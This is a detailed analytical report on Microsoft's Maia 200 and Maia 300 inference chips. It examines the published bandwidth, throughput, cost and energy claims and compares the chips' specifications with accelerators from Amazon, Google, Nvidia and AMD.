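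Microsoft tested two algorithms. In the direct algorithm, every chip sends its piece to the other seven at once. No message has to wait for another, so this works well for small messages. In the ring algorithm, each chip passes pieces to the next, which takes seven steps but uses the bandwidth better for large messages.

The difference comes from the wiring. Four of a chip's seven partners are on the other tray, so with the direct algorithm four-sevenths of the data arrive through the switched links. These links carry only 400 GB/s, which limits the total to 700 GB/s. In a ring, each piece of data enters the other tray once and then travels from chip to chip over the faster direct links.

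A ring does not reduce traffic between trays in an all-to-all exchange, because no two chips receive the same data. The limit for eight chips is again 700 GB/s. Microsoft's Hot Chips result was 655 GB/s, or 94% of that limit. ServeTheHome does not report how many chips took part, but the close match suggests that Microsoft used the same two trays. If so, better software could increase the speed by at most another 7%.

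The limit falls as more trays take part:

| Chips in the all-to-all exchange | Partners on other trays | Upper limit per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8, in two trays | 4 of 7 | 700 GB/s |
| 48, in one rack | 44 of 47 | 427 GB/s |
| 192, in four racks | 188 of 191 | 177 GB/s |

The last row is so low because the links between racks are oversubscribed. A mixture-of-experts model spread across a rack is therefore unlikely to reach 655 GB/s.

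Microsoft also reported almost 1.3 TB/s for all-reduce in BF16. This figure probably counts traffic on the links, not the amount of data the chips add up. On eight chips, each chip has to send 1.75 bytes for every byte of partial sums, so the links limit all-reduce to 0.8 TB/s of partial sums. Traffic of 1.3 TB/s corresponds to 0.74 TB/s of these sums.

In decode, the delay for small messages can matter more than either bandwidth. The 60-layer model from the earlier examples needs 120 all-reduces per token, each with two exchanges. At 5.1 microseconds each, the 240 exchanges would take 1.2 milliseconds, about six times the transmission time calculated for direct links. The delay should be shorter within a tray, where messages do not pass through a switch, but Xu and colleagues give no figure for this. They describe both algorithms as initial implementations and expect more elaborate ones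 to perform better.

### Qwen 2.5 7B

The only complete model in the paper is Qwen 2.5 7B. Xu and colleagues write that they ran it on "a Maia 200 chip" and analysed how it generates the next token after processing 16,384 tokens. PyTorch called standard kernels one after another. The engineers did not fuse any kernels; fusion would have combined several operations and kept more intermediate results on the die. They checked the output against existing GPU software.

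They report 2,434 tokens per second, "more than 70% of the estimated maximum performance". One chip cannot generate a single text that fast. For each token it has to read 14.14 GB of weights and 0.94 GB of KV cache, so the limit is

7,000 GB/s ÷ 15.08 GB = 464 tokens per second.

The reported speed would require 36.7 TB/s, more than five times the chip's memory bandwidth.

Using all 272 MB of SRAM for weights or cache would raise the limit only to 473 tokens per second. Narrower numbers would not close the gap either. With both the weights and the cache in MXFP4, the chip would have to read 4.0 GB per token and could generate 1,748 tokens per second. The paper's matrix and cache sizes are also for 2-byte numbers.

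The most likely explanation is that the chip generated several texts in one batch. The table's figures are calculated assuming 2-byte numbers and a full-length cache for every text.

| Texts generated at once | Data read per step | Limit, all texts together | 2,434 as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 GB | 464 tokens/s | impossible |
| 8 | 21.7 GB | 2,586 tokens/s | 94% |
| 12 | 25.4 GB | 3,305 tokens/s | 74% |
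| 13 | 26.4 GB | 3,453 tokens/s | 70% |
| 16 | 29.2 GB | 3,839 tokens/s | 63% |
| 32 | 44.2 GB | 5,068 tokens/s | 48% |

A batch of 12 or 13 texts best matches "more than 70%", although engineers usually choose powers of two. But Xu and colleagues may have calculated their maximum from the lower bandwidths in the matrix tests instead of the full 7 TB/s. At 51.4% of peak bandwidth, the chip would need to process 27 texts at once to reach 2,434 tokens per second.

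Several chips could also have shared the work. Reaching this result with a single text would take at least six chips. Two full trays would have a limit of 3,713 tokens per second, and the result is 66% of that. This explanation is less likely because the paper mentions one chip.

A misplaced decimal point is possible too. At 243.4 tokens per second, a single chip would use 52% of its bandwidth, about as much as in the matrix tests. But 243.4 is more than 70% of the estimated maximum only if that maximum is below 348 tokens per second, which would mean it was calculated using much less than full bandwidth.

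The paper does not state a batch size, and its description of the matrices assumes one new token at a time. Until Microsoft clarifies the set-up, 2,434 tokens per second cannot be taken as the speed one user would see. Each user would receive 304 tokens per second with a batch of 8 texts, or 90 with a batch of 27. Both speeds exceed the service targets, but Maia's standard kernels would be close to the hardware limit with 8 texts and have a lot of room for improvement with 27.

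### FP4, large models and large networks

Microsoft's headline figure of 10 petaflop/s is for FP4, but neither the paper nor ServeTheHome's report on the talk gives an FP4 matrix result. The design gives some reason for optimism, because a tensor unit reads 1,024-byte blocks and produces the same number of results per cycle in both FP8 and FP4. FP4 should therefore not put more load on the tile's memory than FP8 does.

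An FP4 number takes half the space of an FP8 number, and the tensor unit uses twice as many per second, so HBM has to supply the same number of bytes per second. But every fixed delay wastes twice as much arithmetic. The BF16 and FP8 results show that efficiency at one speed doesn't reliably predict efficiency at another. A fixed delay that loses 0.31% of the arithmetic in BF16 would lose 1.2% in FP8, which is four times as fast, but the chip lost 3% to 4%. Power could also force a lower clock in FP4.

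Qwen 2.5 7B is also much smaller than the models that large services run. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a public benchmark of AI chips, includes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. Its weights would take up 1.49 TB in MXFP4 and need at least seven Maia 200 chips. Testing such a model would involve communication between trays for every token, which the Qwen test on one chip did not.

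Microsoft tested the network with eight chips, but the two-tier design can connect 6,144. A test of eight chips cannot show how well packet spraying works when many racks compete for the same switches, how often switches pause traffic, or how well the system handles broken links. Microsoft runs Maia 200 in production and presumably has such data, but the paper does not include any.

### Public benchmarks

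Independent benchmarks could fill some of these gaps, but Maia 200 does not appear in the available results. The best known is MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) explains that each test fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target. In the "Closed" division, all entrants must use the same model as the reference version. A Maia entry in this division would therefore show whether the chip can be both fast and accurate, which is the main open question about FP4.

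MLCommons published the MLPerf Inference v6.1 results, from a record 30 organisations, on 16 September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian report, covers chips from AMD, Nvidia and Intel and does not mention Maia. According to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, the previous round also had accelerators only from those three companies. MLCommons is developing another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which measures AI services through their programming interfaces. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and Nvidia as the companies that submitted results for the first Endpoints demonstration in March.

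Microsoft takes part in MLPerf with other hardware. MLCommons lists Azure among the 24 organisations in its Training v6.0 round in June. Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B to the required quality in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 Nvidia GPUs in GB200 NVL72 systems, according to *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Maia's limited availability would not rule out an inference entry, because MLPerf has a category for research, development and internal systems.

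Microsoft's absence from MLPerf is weak evidence that Maia 200 performs poorly. Kim notes that Google did not submit its current TPU for v6.0 either. A company that uses its chips mainly for its own services has less to gain from a good result than one that sells them, and preparing an entry takes engineers' time.

InferenceX, formerly called InferenceMAX, has no Maia entry either. Its chip pages cover only Nvidia and AMD, although SemiAnalysis has also published articles on Google's TPU and OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño. Its stated scope is accelerators that are ["actually available to the ML community"], which would exclude Maia 200 as long as outsiders have little access to it.

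Unlike a single paper, InferenceX repeats its tests as software changes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous tests across hundreds of chips. On the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, new software raised the throughput of AMD's MI355X from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU in 26 days. The starting point was unusually poor, but the gain shows why Microsoft's unfused Qwen run is weak evidence of how fast Maia 200 can become with better kernels.

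InferenceX also includes a harder benchmark, AgentX, which replays long coding sessions in which an agent calls the model many times, with contexts that can exceed a million tokens. Often, more than 95% of the needed KV cache is left over from earlier calls, so the system has to store and find it efficiently. Xu and colleagues measured one step with a 16,384-token context, so their result can't be used to judge performance on AgentX.

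An MLPerf result would still not settle Microsoft's claim of 30% better performance per dollar. As Digital Matters points out, the MLCommons release contains no figures for price, cost or energy.

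## Reports from the Azure fleet

Microsoft installed the first Maia 200 chips in its data centres in January 2026. Public information about the chips in service comes mainly from the company's posts, its quarterly investor calls, and press reports that cite unnamed insiders.

### From a late design to the first rack

In June 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft's next Maia chip, code-named Braga, was at least six months late and that mass production had slipped from 2025 to 2026. Reuters relayed the story in *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). Braga was almost certainly Maia 200, since that was the next Maia chip to appear.

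Seven months later, Guthrie announced that AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the arrival of the first packaged part, a die already mounted with its memory. He also said that the time from first silicon (the first chips back from the factory) to the first rack in a data centre was less than half that of "comparable AI infrastructure programs".

Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft counts only from first silicon. Suppose the plan was to have first silicon in January and a rack in August. If the design takes six months longer, first silicon arrives in July and the rack in February. The project is six months late, but the interval Microsoft quotes is still seven months.

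The dates are also consistent. TSMC must have made the chips in 2025 for the January launch, but The Information's report was about mass production, and a full rack needs only 48 chips.

Guthrie credits the speed to a "pre-silicon environment", which modelled the calculations and communication of language models before the chip existed. It let engineers develop the chip, network and software together. They also tested the network and liquid cooling early, so fewer problems remained when the chips arrived.

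Guthrie does not name the comparable programmes, give the number of months or identify the models that ran in the first days. A small model running on untuned software would fit the description. The quick start is therefore good evidence that the first chips had no crippling defect, but it is weak evidence of how fast they were.

### Sites and models

The first site was Azure's US Central region near Des Moines, Iowa. Guthrie wrote that the chip "is deployed" there, but Bloomberg reported the same day that it was still "making its way" to Iowa, so the first installation may have been small. By 29 April 2026, Maia 200 was also live in Arizona, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors on Microsoft's earnings call.

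Microsoft has not named a third site in its main statements since then. Nadella said on Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call that Maia 200 "continues to scale". In October, *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026) described a broad roll-out but did not list regions either. Microsoft is more specific about its Cobalt 200 processors, which it expected to have in more than 25 data centres by the end of July.

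The list of workloads has grown more slowly than the launch suggested.

| Date | In service | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | first chips online | GPT-5.2 and other models, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Foundry; work for the Superintelligence team |
| 29 July | models from OpenAI and from MAI, Microsoft's own model team | – |
| 12 October | Copilot, OpenAI models, MAI models | GitHub Copilot and Foundry by the end of 2026 |

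When Microsoft launched Maia 200, it said the chip would be used in Foundry, its service for businesses building on AI models. Almost nine months later, this was still planned. Microsoft has named only one OpenAI model that runs on the chip, GPT-5.2, and has since stopped saying which ones do.

On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, two days after the chip's launch, Nadella praised the performance of GPT-5.2 "in the gems at SP4", according to the transcript. This is probably a mishearing of "GEMMs at FP4", meaning general matrix multiplications in a 4-bit format. If so, Microsoft was running at least some of GPT-5.2's matrix multiplications in FP4. That would be the first public sign that FP4 is accurate enough for a large commercial model on this chip, but Nadella gave no figures for speed or accuracy and did not say whether this was a test or a live service.

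### Number of chips and outside customers

Microsoft does not publish production figures for Maia 200. A press report in August, citing unnamed people, said that tens of thousands of the chips had been made so far and that uptake was slow. Even 90,000 chips, at 880 W each including surrounding parts, would draw 79 MW. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in each of the three quarters up to June 2026, so Maia 200 is probably a small part of the fleet.

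A Microsoft manager said the company aimed to produce gigawatts' worth of Maia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026). At 880 W each, one gigawatt is enough for 1.1 million chips.

TrendForce's *Microsoft Eyes Maia 300 Launch in Sep* (2026) cites a CNBC report from May that Microsoft was in talks to supply Maia chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In October, Peddie noted that Microsoft still had not named any outside customers or said what share of its AI work would run on Maia.

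OpenAI is not clearly an exception, because Microsoft can run OpenAI's models for its own Copilot users without renting any chips to OpenAI. In July, Nadella listed OpenAI among the customers for the Cobalt processors, but for Maia he mentioned only OpenAI's models.

The lack of outside customers is weak evidence against the chip. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January that the company allocates scarce accelerators first to its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research, and last to Azure customers. Even a successful chip could therefore be used only internally for its first year if it were in short supply. The delay at Foundry is harder to explain this way, because Microsoft's plans included Foundry from the start.

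### Two different savings of 30%

Microsoft has put the chip's cost advantage at about 30% since the launch, but has changed how it words the claim. Total cost of ownership (TCO) covers buying, powering and operating the hardware.

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 30% better performance per dollar | latest hardware in the fleet |
| 28 January | over 30% improved TCO | latest hardware in the fleet |
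| 29 April | over 30% improved tokens per dollar | latest silicon in the fleet |
| 29 July | 30% better performance per dollar | latest hardware in the fleet |
| August | 30% lower TCO and 15% less energy | any other AI accelerator in the fleet |

The August claim implies a larger saving than the January one. The January claim of 1.3 times as much work per dollar means each unit of work costs 23% less (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77). The August claim of a 30% lower cost for the same work means 1.43 times as much work per dollar (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Work that costs $1 billion on the older hardware would cost $769 million under the January claim and $700 million under the August one.

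The August claim, from the paper by Xu and colleagues, also uses a baseline that is harder to beat. The paper's wording means that Maia 200 beats every other accelerator in the fleet by 30%, and the newest one is not always the cheapest to use. The engineers may have made a new calculation from better data, or they may have loosely reworded the January figure, as the "improved TCO" of 28 January suggests. The 23% saving is the safer reading until Microsoft publishes the calculation.

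Secondhand reports have introduced further errors. TrendForce cites a report that running models on Maia 200 costs 30% to 40% less than on Nvidia's newest chips, a figure the report attributes to Microsoft's July investor briefing. The figure probably comes from Nadella's prepared remarks, in which he cited 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in the fleet and, separately, 40% better performance per watt on MAI models. He did not name Nvidia in either comparison.

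### What the 30% includes

Dighe, the Microsoft vice president who discussed the chip on the podcast Semi Doped, uses the 30% figure to mean price-performance for inference. In their architecture post, Dighe and Levin credit the gain to software, silicon, systems and data centres together. The figure therefore compares whole systems and can change when software improves on either side.

Such improvements can exceed 30%. In January, Nadella reported a 50% increase in throughput for the OpenAI models behind Microsoft's Copilots. In April, he reported a 40% improvement for the most-used Copilot models, from software and hardware work. If the older accelerators had become 40% faster after January and Maia had not improved, Maia's 30% lead would have become a 7% deficit. Microsoft still quoted 30% in July. Either Maia improved about as fast as the rest of the fleet, or Nadella was repeating the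 January number.

The baseline, "the latest hardware in our fleet," will also change as new systems enter service. Nadella said in July that Microsoft would be among the first cloud providers to deploy AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

### What it would take to check the claims

Checking either claim would require knowing the baseline chip, the model, the number format, the latency target and the price Microsoft pays per chip. Any of these could change the result by more than 30%.

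A chip limited by memory bandwidth can read MXFP4 weights 1.94 times as fast as MXFP8 weights. If Microsoft compared Maia 200 in FP4 with an older accelerator in FP8, the format alone could account for Maia 200's whole advantage. The comparison would be fair only if the older chip could not use FP4 efficiently and the model's answers were equally good in both formats.

The latency target can matter even more. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on one tray, the chips could serve two long conversations at 20 milliseconds per token, for a total of 100 tokens per second, or 25 at 30 milliseconds, for a total of 833. An accelerator with more memory bandwidth would lose less throughput under the stricter target, so the cheapest chip for a batch job may not be the cheapest for a live chat.

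Cost per token also depends on how busy the chips are. If Microsoft keeps its GPUs busy 78% of the time and its Maia chips only 60%, a 30% advantage in performance per dollar disappears. Maia is at risk of this because it runs fewer of the company's services.

Price matters most for a chip that is slower than its rivals. In its 2025 story, Reuters also reported that Braga was expected to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell in performance. A chip that does 60% as much work as a rival delivers 30% more work per dollar if it costs 46% as much. Microsoft avoids paying another chip designer's profit margin, which makes a low price plausible, but it has to pay for the design work. A hypothetical $1 billion development cost would add $20,000 per chip if spread over 50,000 chips, or $1,000 per chip if spread over a million. Microsoft has not said whether its figures include development costs.

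### The energy claims

The August paper's 15% energy saving is smaller than the one Nadella described in July, since 40% better performance per watt means using 29% less energy for the same work. Both figures could be correct, because Nadella was talking only about MAI models, which Microsoft designs together with its chips, while Xu and colleagues were describing the chip in general. Neither names the hardware used for comparison or says whether the figure includes cooling.

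Lower energy use can explain only a small part of a 30% cost saving. Suppose a workload costs $30,000 on an older accelerator, including $5,000 for electricity (both figures are invented). A 30% cut saves $9,000, but using 15% less electricity saves only $750. The other $8,250 would have to come from cheaper chips or from needing fewer of them.

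## Comparisons with other accelerators

At the launch of Maia 200, Guthrie claimed that the chip had three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and higher FP8 performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU (tensor processing unit). Amazon and Google design these chips for their own clouds, as Microsoft does with Maia. The table compares Microsoft's figures with those Amazon and Google publish, all for dense matrices.

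| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 (teraflop/s) | 10,145 | 2,517 | none listed |
| Peak FP8 (teraflop/s) | 5,072 | 2,517 | 4,614 |
| Peak BF16 (teraflop/s) | 1,268 | 671 | 2,307 |
| HBM | 216 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, each way | 1.4 TB/s | about 1.3 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s |
| Largest scale-up network | 6,144 chips | 144 chips | 9,216 chips |
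| Chip power | 750 W | not published | not published |

By these figures, Maia 200 is four times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4, which is more than the "three times" Microsoft claims, though Microsoft may have meant three times more, or four times as fast. Maia 200 is twice as fast as Trainium3 in FP8, and its speed doubles in FP4, while Trainium3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8. If a model needs FP8 arithmetic to stay accurate, Maia 200 is therefore only twice as fast.

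Maia 200's lead over Trainium3 is even smaller in decode with few users. Trainium3 can also store weights in MXFP4, so both chips read the same number of bytes per token. Maia 200's advantage is its 43% higher memory bandwidth.

Maia 200's FP8 lead over the TPU is only 10%, and it falls to 2% at 2 GHz, the clock speed in Microsoft's laboratory tests. Maia 200's best measured FP8 rate, about 4,530 teraflop/s, is slightly below the TPU's theoretical peak, but the TPU won't fully reach that peak either. In BF16, the TPU is 1.8 times as fast as Maia 200. Google lists no FP4 rate for the TPU, but the chip could still use 4-bit weights to reduce memory traffic during decode.

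Maia 200 and Google's TPUs differ in network topology as well as bandwidth. xpu.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell’s Efficiency* points out that Google connects 64 TPUs directly in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Each TPU has less than half of Maia 200's bandwidth, but Maia 200 links directly to only three other chips.

### Nvidia and AMD

Guthrie's claim covers only "first-party silicon" from the largest cloud companies, which excludes Nvidia and AMD, the two main sellers of AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X were all on the market before Maia 200 launched. The Nvidia figures here are for the chips in its 72-GPU racks.

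| | Maia 200 | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4, dense (petaflop/s) | 10.1 | 10 | 15 | 10.1 |
| Peak FP8, dense (petaflop/s) | 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| HBM | 216 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, each way | 1.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.5 TB/s |
| Chip power | 750 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,400 W |
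| FP4 teraflop/s per watt | 13.5 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| FP4 operations per byte of bandwidth | 1,449 | 1,250 | 1,875 | 1,258 |
| Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 9.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

xpu.pub describes Maia 200's raw performance as similar to Blackwell's at much lower power. That is right for the B200 but not for the B300, which has a 48% higher FP4 peak. The heading "FP4 Throughput Leadership" in Signal65's infographic on Maia 200 therefore holds only among the cloud companies' own chips.

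Maia 200's advantage is power efficiency. Its peak FP4 performance per watt is 26% higher than the B300's and 62% higher than the B200's. Its memory bandwidth per watt, which matters more for decode, is 63% higher than the B300's. TSMC's 3 nm process may explain part of the advantage, since Blackwell uses an older process, but it cannot explain all of it, because the MI355X's compute dies are also made in a 3 nm process. The GPUs also have about twice Maia 200's BF16 speed and include circuits for scientific computing that an inference chip can leave out.

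Maia 200's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is less unusual. It falls between those of the B200 and the B300, so the inference chip was balanced much like general-purpose GPUs of its time.

### How specification tables mislead

Nvidia often advertises sparse rates. The B200's sparse FP4 rate is 20 petaflop/s, and comparing it with Maia 200's dense rate of 10.1 would make the B200 look twice as fast. Halving Nvidia's sparse rates does not always give the dense rates, since the B300's sparse rate is also 20 petaflop/s but its dense rate is 15.

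A fair comparison of performance per watt has to use chip power for both products or rack power for both, because power figures can cover different amounts of equipment. Maia 200's lead over the B300 in FP4 performance per watt falls from 26% to 8% if each Maia 200 needs the 880 W in Microsoft's comparison table instead of 750 W. Microsoft rates the successor, Maia 300, at 950 W per chip, but a full rack of 96 draws up to 167 kW, or 1.74 kW per chip.

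The ranking of accelerators can depend on the number format used to compare them. Microsoft emphasised FP4, the format in which Maia 200 does best against the other clouds' chips. Maia 200 and AMD's MI355X are level in both FP4 and FP8, but the MI355X would appear twice as fast in a comparison of FP6 rates, because it multiplies FP6 numbers as fast as FP4 ones, while Maia 200 multiplies them only as fast as FP8 ones.

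These figures are all theoretical peaks, not measured speeds. Microsoft has published no FP4 matrix measurement for Maia 200, so its FP4 peak, the most prominent number in the launch table, is also among the least tested. Measured differences between chips can differ widely from the ratios of their peaks. SemiAnalysis' *Benchmark metrics* lists an article on agentic inference whose headline includes the phrase "67x better Performance per Dollar" for Nvidia's newer Rubin rack. Rubin's FP4 peak is at most five times the B200's, so software, batch size and the choice of baseline must account for much of such a gain.

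Gartner's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 Rewrites the Rules of Agent Intelligence per Watt* (2026) calls FLOPs "a vanity metric" and argues that groups of agents are limited by how much context a system can keep in memory within its power budget. Maia 200 does well on that measure, with 0.29 GB of HBM per watt compared with 0.21 for the B300 and the MI355X. But Gartner published this on launch day, and memory capacity per watt, like FLOPs, is a specification that doesn't show how quickly the chip can use the stored context.

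### Maia 300

Microsoft announced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and plans the first production deployments for 2027. Borkar and Dighe's architecture post is the main source, and several trade publications report the same specifications.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute silicon | one die, TSMC N3P | four chiplets, TSMC N2P (2 nm) |
| HBM | 216 GB of HBM3e | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
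| Chip power | 750 W | 950 W |
| Chips in a rack | 48 | 96 |
| HBM in a rack | 10.4 TB | 27.6 TB |
| HBM bandwidth of a rack | 0.34 PB/s | 1.7 PB/s |
| Rack power | not published | up to 167 kW |
| Largest two-tier network | 6,144 chips | 12,288 chips |

The 950 W figure comes from Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026). The headline of Schilling's *Microsoft Maia 300* (2026) gives 1 kW, probably the same figure rounded.

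Microsoft claims that a Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The newer rack has twice as many chips, each with 2.57 times the bandwidth, which accounts for a factor of 5.1. Peddie reports an increase of up to 36% in compute, which matches the remaining factor of 1.36, but more compute does not speed up memory-bound work. Larger batches, better use of the available bandwidth, and narrower weights are more likely sources. Maia 300 can store numbers in fewer than 3 bits and convert them in hardware. If Microsoft used such a format only on the newer chip, part of the sevenfold gain comes from a change to the model, and its effect on accuracy would matter.

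Microsoft's claims also allow an estimate of Maia 200's minimum rack power. If a Maia 300 rack has seven times the throughput and more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of a Maia 200 rack, it draws less than 2.8 times as much power. A Maia 200 rack would then draw at least 60 kW, or 1.24 kW per accelerator, compared with the chips' combined TDP of 36 kW. This estimate holds only if both claims refer to the same test, which Microsoft has not confirmed.

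Maia 300 keeps software-defined dataflow, an Ethernet-based network, trays of four accelerators and the focus on inference. Several of the changes match weak points of Maia 200:

| Maia 200 | Change in Maia 300 |
|---|---|
| Decode often waits for HBM | 2.57 times the bandwidth, but at most 36% more compute |
| Only four chips share the fastest links | switches connect all 96 chips in a rack |
| Fixed split between links within the tray and links to switches | adjustable split between traffic inside the rack and between racks |
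| Vector processors may hold back attention | new vector instructions for softmax and format conversion |
| One die close to the largest printable size | four compute chiplets, with separate dies for memory control and input/output |

The network change is the clearest sign that Microsoft found a limit in Maia 200's design. Microsoft had defended the chip's direct links as a way to use fewer switches, but a Maia 300 rack has six switch chips. Peddie writes that Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism within a rack and lets experts and pipeline stages extend across racks. The increase in memory bandwidth is weaker evidence of a flaw in Maia 200, because HBM4 was not available in volume when Microsoft designed the chip, and its 7 TB/s was close to its rivals' bandwidth.

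Maia 300 is somewhat harder to install than Maia 200. Liquid cooling removes more than 80% of a Maia 300 rack's 167 kW of heat, and air removes the rest. The rest can be as much as 33 kW, more than an ordinary cloud rack gives off in total. Microsoft still offers a heat exchanger unit for air-cooled buildings, but the building's air conditioning would then have to remove all 167 kW.

### The newest rivals

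Maia 300 will compete with newer chips than those in Microsoft's launch table. Nvidia presented Rubin and AMD presented the MI455X in January 2026. In April, Google announced an eighth TPU generation with separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Amazon aims for Trainium4 to have at least six times the FP4 speed and four times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3. The Maia 300 row assumes that the 36% increase in compute applies to FP4.

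| | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Peak FP4 (petaflop/s) | FP4 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 300 | 288 GB | 18 TB/s | up to 13.8 (estimate) | up to 770 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 50 | 2,270 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 40 | 2,040 |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 | 1,170 |
| Amazon Trainium4 (targets) | – | 19.6 TB/s | 15.1 | 770 |

Rubin's 50 petaflop/s figure is for inference and relies on hardware that compresses data as it runs. For training, Nvidia gives 35 petaflop/s, or about 1,590 operations per byte.

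Nvidia and AMD have raised arithmetic throughput faster than memory bandwidth since Blackwell and the MI355X, while Microsoft has roughly halved its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Amazon's targets imply nearly the same ratio as Maia 300's. A chip with less arithmetic throughput can be cheaper and cooler and loses little performance in decode, but it is at a serious disadvantage in prefill. Rubin's peak FP4 throughput is at least 3.6 times Maia 300's, so an operator with long prompts and short answers would need many more Maia 300s to match it.

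A Maia 300 chip has 18% less memory bandwidth than a Rubin chip, but a Maia 300 rack has more than a Rubin rack because Microsoft installs 96 chips per rack and Nvidia installs 72. The Maia 300 rack has 1.73 PB/s, compared with 1.58 PB/s for the Rubin rack and 1.41 PB/s for AMD's 72-chip Helios rack. The Helios rack has the most memory of the three, at 31 TB.

Maia 300 may face newer competition within a year of its first deployment. Microsoft itself plans to be an early user of Rubin and Helios, and Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra, a faster version of Rubin, in 2027.

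### The dispute over tokens per watt

Microsoft's main efficiency claim for Maia 300 is 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which Deutscher takes to mean Nvidia's products. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the claim. According to Frontier, the trade publication TechTarget objects that Microsoft has not disclosed the models, latency targets or assumptions behind its measurements in enough detail for others to repeat them. Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly.

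"Tokens per watt" is short for tokens per second per watt, which is the same as tokens per joule. It depends heavily on how an operator runs the hardware. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on one Maia 200 tray, relaxing the latency target from 20 to 30 milliseconds per token raised throughput from 100 to 833 tokens per second. If the four chips draw their full 3 kW in both cases, the energy per token falls from 30 joules to 3.6, a factor of about eight. A 40% advantage in tokens per watt therefore can't be interpreted without a latency target.

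Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, says that one AI cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on its configuration and use. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, by contrast, calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed" and claims the highest value for NVIDIA's Blackwell racks. Microsoft claims to beat leading GPUs on the same metric. Both companies could be right about their own tests, since the best chip for one model and response time may not be the best for another.

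Microsoft's own claims are also hard to reconcile. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, reports that Maia 200 delivers 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs on features of Teams, Copilot and Cowork. If Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, it should deliver 4.25 times as many tokens per watt as those GPUs on the same work, not 1.4 times. Microsoft may have compared Maia 300 with newer GPUs, which would have to be about three times as efficient as the earlier ones. Rubin might be, at least in some tests. Alternatively, the 1.7 may come from workloads Microsoft had tuned for Maia, and the 1.4 from a broader or harder set.

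Maia 300 could plausibly lead in decode, because it has about twice Maia 200's bandwidth per watt of chip power and more than three times the B300's. Its specifications do not support a general lead over GPUs, because prefill depends on arithmetic and Microsoft has not said how much of its test was prefill. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark reports tokens per megawatt for Nvidia and AMD systems on named models, so practitioners could answer most of their questions if it included Maia.
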